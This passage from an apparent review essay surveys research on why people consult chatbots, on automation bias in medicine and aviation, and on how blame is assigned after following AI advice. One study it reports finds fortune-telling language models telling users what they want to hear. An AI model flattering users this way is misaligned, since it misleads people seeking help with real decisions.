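When Cheng and colleagues asked their donors why they took personal questions to AI, the most common reasons concerned convenience. Eighty-one percent said it was available when they needed it, and 65 percent said it was faster or easier than asking a person. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a similar motive for simple tasks, where both people who used AI and people who did not tended to say they were saving time. Fifty-eight percent of the donors also said AI felt less judgmental than a person. This reason relates more directly to responsibility, because someone who asks a chatbot doesn't have to explain herself to a friend who might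 disapprove.

Other donors described self-doubt or exhaustion. One spoke of "decision overwhelm", and another turned to AI for decisions mainly under stress. A third wrote "I doubt myself a LOT" and worried about doing or saying the wrong thing. This worry suggests that the donor felt strongly responsible, at least at the moment of asking, because a person who did not feel responsible for the result would have no reason to worry about getting it wrong.

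Self-doubt may also result from asking. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected accounts from 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, about a quarter of whom considered themselves dependent. Participants saw delegation as part of dependence, along with constant use and the wish for efficiency, and described losing abilities and confidence. These are people's impressions of themselves and their friends, so they cannot show whether the self-doubt or the asking came first.

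Some people combine a chatbot with an older oracle. Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed tarot users who draw cards and ask an AI to interpret them, partly to deal with self-doubt and partly to hear another point of view. Prock and colleagues suggest that shuffling gives a reading its authority because the cards then seem not to be the reader's choice. This is close to Boyer's account of why diviners throw pebbles. It also suggests that these users do not find a chatbot detached enough by itself, or at least that they like having the cards as well.

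*AI Fortune Teller* (Kwon, Yoo and Kang, 2026) describes a video artwork for which seven people in their twenties and thirties took career questions to what they believed was an AI counselor. The answers came from a *mudang*, a traditional Korean shaman, who worked from each person's name, photograph and date of birth. The artists used ChatGPT to make his readings sound like a machine's. They also had everyone fill in a 33-item questionnaire so that the advice would seem to rest on data, but ignored the responses. One participant, talking about why people consult AI or fortune-tellers, said that doing what someone told you to do "takes off the burden. You can blame it on them!"

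This sounds more like private relief than the public shift that Park described. It was also a general remark, not a report of having blamed anyone. When the artists revealed the shaman, all seven kept their original attitude to the advice and said that the decision was theirs. One said of ignoring an AI's warning, "Even if I fail, that's on me." The seven were acquaintances of the artists and were speaking on camera, where few people would say that they meant to avoid responsibility.

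Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a larger and more varied sample in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*. They analyzed 1,045 social media posts about asking models such as DeepSeek to tell fortunes, often from the user's date and time of birth, and interviewed 20 users. The posts were mostly about romance, careers and general luck; 36 percent were skeptical and 28 percent were trusting. The interviewees wanted help with decisions, comfort, entertainment or someone to talk to. Seventeen of them noticed the model telling them what they wanted to hear, and two welcomed it.

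Lin and colleagues conclude that the readings reassured people and affected when they made decisions more than what they decided. Seventeen interviewees tried a reading during the session and rated their confidence about some outcome, such as losing weight, before and after. Their confidence changed by about 10 points out of 100 on average. One interviewee, who was strongly considering leaving a job, asked about career prospects and received advice from the model not to quit in 2025. The advice matched worries the interviewee already had, and they stayed in the job.

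Lin and colleagues count that case as a change of timing, but for someone in the bookkeeper's position, putting off a resignation for months is a large part of the decision. The worries alone might have caused the same delay, and interviews cannot show how much the reading contributed. The interviews do suggest that these users were looking for support for something they already half believed, as the sick Gisu schoolboy was when he tested his diviner.

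There is little evidence about blame itself. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) asked people how they would justify a new employee's choice between an AI and a human expert. In one condition, where the person had chosen the expert although most others favored the AI, blaming the expert was a recurring theme. People who had chosen the AI expressed regret more often, which is not what someone looking for a scapegoat would want, though the situation was imaginary.

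People say they consult language models mostly for convenience, often because they doubt themselves or want reassurance, and very rarely to have something to blame. They may be hiding that last motive or be unaware of it, but a private chat would be a poor way to shift blame in front of other people.

Responsibility can still shift without anyone intending it. A person who asks a chatbot only to save time may later feel that the choice was not quite hers, and people usually look for an excuse after a decision has gone wrong. The bookkeeper may well have asked because it was quick and she was tired of arguing with herself. She didn't need an excuse until her savings ran low and her friend asked why she had quit.

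## Automation bias: following a machine's wrong advice

Suppose the bookkeeper also asked her chatbot whether she could leave at once, and it said yes. Her contract, which requires three months' notice, was in a nearby drawer, but she didn't check it. Unlike "Should I quit?", this question has a right answer, which she could have found in five minutes. Psychologists call her mistake automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

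Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as she did. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. If she had asked only how long her savings would last, she might have made an omission error instead, resigning just as abruptly because the chatbot never mentioned notice periods.

### From cockpits to clinics

The idea comes from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25 percent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist (retold in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 2026). In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave what became the standard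 definition of automation bias, which is errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, and half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

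Even so, students with the aid did better overall, because the aid was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

Researchers disagree about why people make these errors. Skitka and her colleagues emphasized the wish to save mental effort. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced automation bias to people trusting a system more than it deserves. A bookkeeper who wants to save effort doesn't read her contract, while one who trusts the chatbot too much might read it and still believe the chatbot. Jovchevski and colleagues count both as automation bias, but they regard the first as negligence and the second as deference.

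Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people did something similar to reading the contract and then ignoring it. Participants looked at another player's record and judged how likely that player was to cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, only 6 percent cooperated without advice, but 44 percent did after receiving advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

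### Failing to check and wanting cover

Automation bias is distinct from displacement of responsibility, though the two are easy to confuse, because a person can fail to check a machine's advice without any responsibility shifting. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* conflates them when it describes both kinds of error as a transfer of responsibility from a psychologist's judgment to an algorithm. A doctor at the end of a night shift, for example, might accept a wrong dose from a prescribing system because she is too tired to look it up. She and the hospital may still think of the prescription as entirely her own.

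An official who follows a risk score he knows is poor, so that nobody can blame him, has not been fooled by it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software that predicts reoffending particularly reliable but still preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias. It is much closer to Park's account of why people consult diviners. However, the survey recorded what people said they preferred, not how they decided actual cases.

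Someone watching the doctor and the official would see the same thing, a person doing what a machine recommended. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the situation and see whether their behavior changed too. These are the results one would expect:

| Change in the situation | A person who fails to check | A person who wants cover |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer becomes easier to look up | Follows wrong advice less often | Little change |
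| Nobody else will learn what the machine advised | Little change | Follows wrong advice less often |
| The person will have to justify the decision | Checks more, and so follows wrong advice less often | Depends on whether the audience accepts the machine's advice as a reason |

Most experiments on automation bias vary only whether the advice is right, so a high rate of following wrong advice is not evidence that people wanted to avoid responsibility.

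Skitka's experiment hints at a connection between handing over responsibility and making errors. Afterward, the students rated their agreement with statements such as "The AMA allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events" (the AMA was the monitoring aid). Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This could mean that handing over responsibility made them careless. But the sample was only 39 students, and those who had followed the aid without looking may have been describing what they did.

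### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

The most direct way to study commission errors is to give people bad advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary medical resources or both. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

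Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors' scores on those cases would have been about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

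The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from correct advice raising scores. If unaided doctors would have scored 75 percent, for example, the wrong advice would have lowered their scores only slightly.

The same caution applies to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent. The lack of good advice can hardly explain the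 whole difference, since it would mean that inexperienced radiologists working alone were right only one time in five.

Other experiments included an unaided comparison, and they suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in the simpler scenarios, students who received wrong advice made 66 percent more commission errors and 33 percent more omission errors than students with no decision support. The students who received wrong advice also looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

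### Twenty-nine right switches and 38 wrong ones

In these trials the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used the actual estimates of a working AI system, including its errors. The researchers asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists estimated the same images again with the AI's figure in view. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

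Some genetic tests are reliable only if at least 25 percent of the cells in the sample are tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, a specialist whose original estimate was on the opposite side of 25 percent from the AI's switched to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, for a net loss of nine correct judgments. The study's automation bias rate, about 7 percent, is the 38 switches to a wrong judgment divided by the 560 assessments.

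With the AI's advice, these specialists' estimates came closer to the truth on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the ten-second limit. But an estimate can become more accurate and still move to the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose 24 percent of the cells in an image are tumor cells. A specialist who first says 10 percent and later says 26 has reduced her error from 14 points to two, but the study would count this as a correct judgment that became wrong.

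The balance of good and bad switches also depends on how often the AI is wrong. This system did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The same specialists might have gained from switching with a better system.

Some of the 38 bad switches may not have been due to the AI. A specialist who said 24 percent one day might well say 26 percent two weeks later without any help. Jovchevski and colleagues treat these cases as people deferring to a machine despite having reached the right answer themselves. To show that the AI caused the switches, the study would have needed a group that made both sets of estimates alone. The specialists may not even have remembered their earlier answers.

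Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the specialists gave to the AI's figure. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the usual measure is

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

A specialist who estimates 10 percent, sees an AI estimate of 50 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that measures the size of a change but not its direction, and found an average of 0.51. Moving about halfway is sensible if the adviser is as good as you are and reached its answer independently, but less so if it is wrong about half the images.

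Time pressure raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 bad switches with the time limit and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

### What a bias rate leaves out

The 7 percent figure is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It does not measure how often a specialist who had the right answer gave it up when the AI disagreed.

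In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After answering a question, each physician saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent.

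| When the physician and the model disagreed | Number of decisions | Physician changed her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 171 | 110 (64%), adopting the right answer |
| Physician right, model wrong | 48 | 17 (35%), giving up the right answer |

The 17 cases of automation bias make up about 2 percent of the study's 736 decisions, but 35 percent of those in which a physician had the right answer and the model contradicted it. The first figure is useful for judging how much harm the aid does, and the second for judging whether physicians can catch its mistakes.

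The table also shows why an aid can help overall even when people often miss its mistakes. At these rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if the bottom row had more than about 1.8 times as many cases as the top row (64 divided by 35). In the study, the top row had more than three times as many cases as the bottom row. The calculation assumes that physicians would trust a less accurate aid just as much, but they might trust it less once they noticed its errors.

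The harm from automation bias can be small when the aid is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, of which the AI got only 120 wrong. In 32 readings, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. More readings improved than worsened. The pathologists may have been good at resisting wrong advice, but they also rarely received any.

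### When people do not follow the machine

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without (one of the nine appears twice in its list). Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. These workers judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and could earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, which included all four that found no bias.

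Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from people who had no reason to try. The bookkeeper had a strong reason to get the answer right but was not an expert on employment contracts, so she falls somewhere between the two groups. Expertise doesn't always protect people either. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, although the task was familiar to them.

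Trials closer to ordinary practice are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of a model's responses. They usually caught these errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they worked with the model. But the 6.5 percent is their own count, so it may leave out fabrications they did not notice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss an occasional bad decision.

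People also reject good advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. Making doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more good advice.

Officials may accept advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments that tested this. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the group of the person being judged, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not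 find it in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had recently made Dutch officials more careful.

In selective adherence, a person follows only the advice he likes. He is still using his own judgment, though not well, so this has little to do with failing to check. But it could easily help him displace responsibility. An official who already distrusts an applicant can follow the algorithm if it recommends rejecting her and overrule it otherwise. If he follows it and she complains, he can truthfully say that the algorithm recommended the rejection.

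According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts wrote for policymakers, the evidence that reliance on AI encourages automation bias is early. This seems fair. Experiments clearly show that people can follow wrong advice even when they could have caught the error, but how often this happens in everyday work is much less certain. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, concludes that hospitals cannot assume people will review AI output effectively and consistently.

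### Deciding before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to have people make up their own minds before they see the AI's advice. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view, and used the AI more appropriately when they saw the recommendation afterward.

A randomized trial with 70 American clinicians, reported by Everett, Bunning and colleagues in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no benefit from having clinicians give their own analysis before reading a language model's. Scores averaged 85 percent for clinicians who read the AI's analysis first and 82 percent for those who gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who read the AI's analysis first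 did significantly better, by about 9 points.

This trial provides little evidence about protection against wrong advice, because the AI was usually right. The AI alone scored at least as well as clinicians who used it, so a clinician who kept her own answer would often have kept a worse one. Deciding before consulting the aid is more useful when the aid is unreliable, but people rarely know in advance whether it is.

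People can abandon a correct answer even if they decided on it before seeing the machine's advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician could influence the AI. In the 58 cases they examined, the AI's analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when it went first and 48 percent of the time when it went second, after seeing the clinician's answers. A second opinion is less useful if it partly copies the first, so the bookkeeper would do better to write down what she thinks her notice period is and not tell the chatbot when she asks.

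### Explanations, sources and training

Explanations may not help people reject wrong advice, because the explanation for a wrong answer is often convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

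Chanda and colleagues found that cited sources both helped and misled physicians. When most of the physicians who checked the model's sources thought that at least one supported its answer, the model was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise. Physicians were therefore right to take the sources seriously. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had the correct answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model, and in 2 of 25 if they did not.

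Unlike someone who leaves a contract unread, these physicians did some checking. They read the sources and became more confident in a wrong answer. The comparison cannot prove that the sources changed their minds, though, because a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's.

Telling people to check seems to achieve little. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways of reducing errors. Some students were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Some worked in pairs, with both students responsible for monitoring the instruments. None of these measures had a significant effect. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students who received this training made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84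 for those with ordinary instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors, which are harder to guard against because no instruction appears on the screen to prompt a check.

The doctors in Pakistan had much longer training and still did worse with flawed recommendations. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

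### Making people answer for their decisions

Mosier and colleagues tested whether holding professional pilots accountable would make them check automation more, as it should if people follow machines partly because they feel less responsible. Holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

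This is one of the few findings that connect felt responsibility with automation bias. If feeling responsible makes people check, a chatbot that makes its users feel less responsible will also make them less likely to catch its mistakes. But the comparison was not planned in advance, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments without one causing the other.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may have made no difference to the pilots because they were already used to answering for their flying.

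The result fits the idea that the students had been failing to check. It does not show that accountability would also work on people who want an excuse. In that experiment, "the aid told me to" was no defense, because both the students and the people who would judge them knew that the instruments were more reliable than the aid.

At work, following a machine's advice can be safer for the worker than overriding it. NarxCare is an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. According to research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, doctors who prescribe against the score risk being labeled "overprescribers", which can damage their reputation, and in the worst case they can lose their license. Even a doctor who has examined the patient carefully and concluded that the score is wrong has a reason to follow it, and that reason is stronger the more closely she expects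 others to examine her prescriptions.

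## Who is blamed when a machine's advice turns out badly

A doctor who follows a risk score to protect her license assumes that people will blame her less if she does. Park thought much the same of people who consulted diviners, but he had no comparison to test the idea. Economists and psychologists have since run experiments that provide one.

### Passing an unfair choice to another person

Researchers studied how blame moves between people before they studied machines. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich play a game for money in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and player B and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to B. Afterward, one of the two players who stood to lose could pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others. Bartling and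 Fischbacher measured blame by these deductions.

When A chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment, worth about $10 at the time. When he left the choice to B and B chose unfairly, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. By leaving the choice to B, A avoided about 70 percent of the punishment for an outcome just as good for him.

Players seem to have anticipated this. When punishment was possible, 56 percent of the A players passed the choice on, compared with 17 percent when it was not. In a ten-round version, A players passed the choice on more often as they gained experience, and the victims did not learn to punish them more for it.

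A did not escape blame entirely. Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each player's responsibility by how much he raised the probability of the unfair outcome. In their main experiment, 17 percent of A players chose unfairly, and 56 percent passed the choice to B players, who chose unfairly 40 percent of the time. Before anyone moved, the chance of an unfair split was therefore about 39 percent (0.17 + 0.56 × 0.4). Passing the choice to B raised it to 40 percent, and B's unfair choice raised it to 100. By this measure, victims who knew these rates would attribute about 2 percent of the increase to A, but he received a quarter of the punishment. The measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions, but it seems incomplete, because victims may also have blamed A for not choosing the fair split when he could have.

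In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerized die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40 percent of the time. He lost 4.64 points when he chose the unfair split himself and 2.98 when the die landed on it, about 36 percent fewer. So the die gave him some protection, but only about half as much as delegating to a person did, perhaps because there was nobody else to punish.

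In both versions of the game, A gave up the decision, whereas the bookkeeper only took advice and still had to write the resignation letter. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that managers hire consultants, who only advise, partly to shift blame for unpopular decisions, but their game did not test this.

### How responsible the overseer of a drone feels

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system grayed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

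People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

None of the participants could have prevented the last crash, but people with two options felt more responsible than people with one. Their feeling seems to have depended on having an apparent alternative, even though it would not have worked. Participants could also reject all the actions, but they did this in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think rejecting them all was not a meaningful choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone.

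Everyone gave their ratings after a crash, so the experiment cannot show whether people felt more or less responsible after the system's error than they would have after a safe flight. It is also unclear whether they shifted any responsibility to the machine. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

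When a chatbot recommends leaving a job, the user can still choose to stay. If the drone result carries over to advice, the bookkeeper should feel about as responsible as she would have without the chatbot, unless she concludes from its answer that she has no real alternative.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to find the opposite, that working with an AI makes people take more of the responsibility. In four studies, they asked 1,801 people to imagine a two-member team that processed bank loans. Participants were on the team in some versions and read about an employee in others. The other member was either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story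 didn't indicate which member had made it.

Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. They consistently gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. In one study, people gave themselves 59 points with an AI teammate and 48 with a human one. The increase was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information.

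Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less free to choose because it works within limits that others set. In the study that tested this, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Ratings of the teammate's mental abilities did not explain it. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to justify the answer they had just given.

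The results conflict less than they appear to. Faas and colleagues compared people who had more choice with people who had less, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Neither experiment included anyone who worked without a machine or a colleague. A loan officer who made the same mistake alone would presumably bear nearly all of the responsibility. People who imagined an AI teammate gave themselves between 48 and 59 points out of 100, so they may have shifted a large share of the responsibility to the AI, though less than they would have shifted to a colleague.

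On the slider, any responsibility a participant gave up had to go to the teammate, whereas the drone overseers rated themselves, the AI and its developer separately and could hold all three fully responsible. The overseers had also just made ten decisions under time pressure, while the loan officers' mistake was imaginary.

People may assign responsibility to whoever seemed to have a choice, which would explain both results. In the loan stories the human seemed to have a choice, but when drone overseers had only one option, hardly anyone did. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if procedures left the human little discretion.

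### How onlookers punish people who took advice

In October 2024, a lawyer who had relied on AI tools filed court documents containing false information, and a judge recommended a $15,000 fine. Relying on AI did not excuse him, but nobody knows whether he would have faced a larger fine without it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) cite this case in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* and ran an experiment that included a comparison group without advice.

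Sixty people first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Another 633 people, a representative sample of Americans, then judged the choices. For each choice, a judge could spend up to 20 points of their own money, and each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

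| What the selfish person had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 |

Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about 20 percent, from an average loss of about 65 pence to 52. Judges spent nearly the same number of points on punishment whether the advice came from an AI (4.33) or a person (4.35).

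The judges also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser. When the person had followed selfish advice, the judges gave 37.8 percent of it to a human adviser and 35.7 percent to an AI. This gap is much smaller than the one in the loan studies, perhaps because the judges knew exactly what the adviser and the person had each done. Leib and colleagues treat the result as exploratory and suggest that the difference may be too small to affect punishment, or that judges who could punish only one party paid less attention to the other.

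So AI advice displaced some of the responsibility that judges assigned, and it reduced punishment as much as human advice did. But unlike the bookkeeper, the people in this experiment had not sought advice. Onlookers might be less forgiving of her, particularly if they suspected she had wanted an excuse. The judges also saw only which option the adviser had recommended, not the text of the advice, so they could not hold a person responsible for believing a bad argument.

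People who want to share responsibility may prefer a human adviser. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers with this motive preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. But in an earlier experiment by Leib and colleagues, people felt they shared responsibility as much with an AI adviser as with a human one.

Advice can also increase blame when the person ignores it. Judges spent about 13 percent more on punishing selfish people who had ignored advice to be generous than on punishing selfish people who had received no advice. If the chatbot had told the bookkeeper to stay and she had left anyway, her friend might think worse of her than if she had never asked. She could avoid this by keeping the conversation to herself, but a doctor usually can't hide what the hospital's software recommended, because the records may show it.

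### Mock jurors and doctors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge a malpractice case in which chemotherapy had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and her doctor had accepted or rejected it. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024.

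Both papers compare accepting advice with rejecting it. In the original study, accepting a recommendation of the standard dose was rated 5.77 and rejecting it 3.87. But a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual one, so part of the gap comes from the treatment. Grouping the American results by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the dose from the effect of accepting or rejecting the advice.

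| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Larger, 2020 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Standard, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| Larger, 2023 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

Jurors thought better of a doctor when the AI had agreed with her, and the size of this effect did not depend on which dose she gave. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the overall pattern held up, but the effect of the AI's agreement was about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. Attitudes to AI may have changed between the studies, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

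German courts rely mainly on medical experts they appoint themselves, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The AI's agreement raised their ratings by 0.76 points for the larger dose and by 0.24 for the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern was reversed among German laypeople, whose ratings rose by 0.07 points for the larger dose and 0.30 for the standard one. An AI's agreement may therefore protect a doctor who chooses an unusual treatment better when other physicians judge her than when laypeople do.

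These comparisons cannot show whether agreement with the AI protects a doctor or disagreement harms her, because every doctor in the stories had an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that included a doctor without one. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In one, the radiologist failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain:

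- When the story did not mention AI, 56 percent of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50 percent did.
- When the AI had found it, nearly 75 percent did.

The radiologist was blamed slightly less if the AI had made the same mistake, and much more if she had contradicted an AI that was right. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI is always right. When participants learned how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, the share who sided with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist had made the mistake fell from a half to a third. They may have decided that a radiologist could be forgiven for missing something that such software also misses.

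Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment in which members of the same team tested a change in procedure. They told 282 mock jurors that the AI had flagged the scan and that the radiologist had still wrongly concluded there was no bleeding. Nearly 75 percent found that she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when she had also read it beforehand. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who made up their own minds before seeing the AI's analysis were no more accurate, but doing so might still help a doctor defend herself. The jurors may also have been less critical because she read the scan twice, since the experiment did not include a radiologist who did so after the AI's warning.

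Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists now have a reason not to disagree with AI. Suppose a radiologist is fairly sure that the software has raised a false alarm. If she dismisses it and is wrong, a jury may hold the warning against her. If she orders another scan, the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost. She would be ordering the scan to protect herself, though it would look like automation bias.

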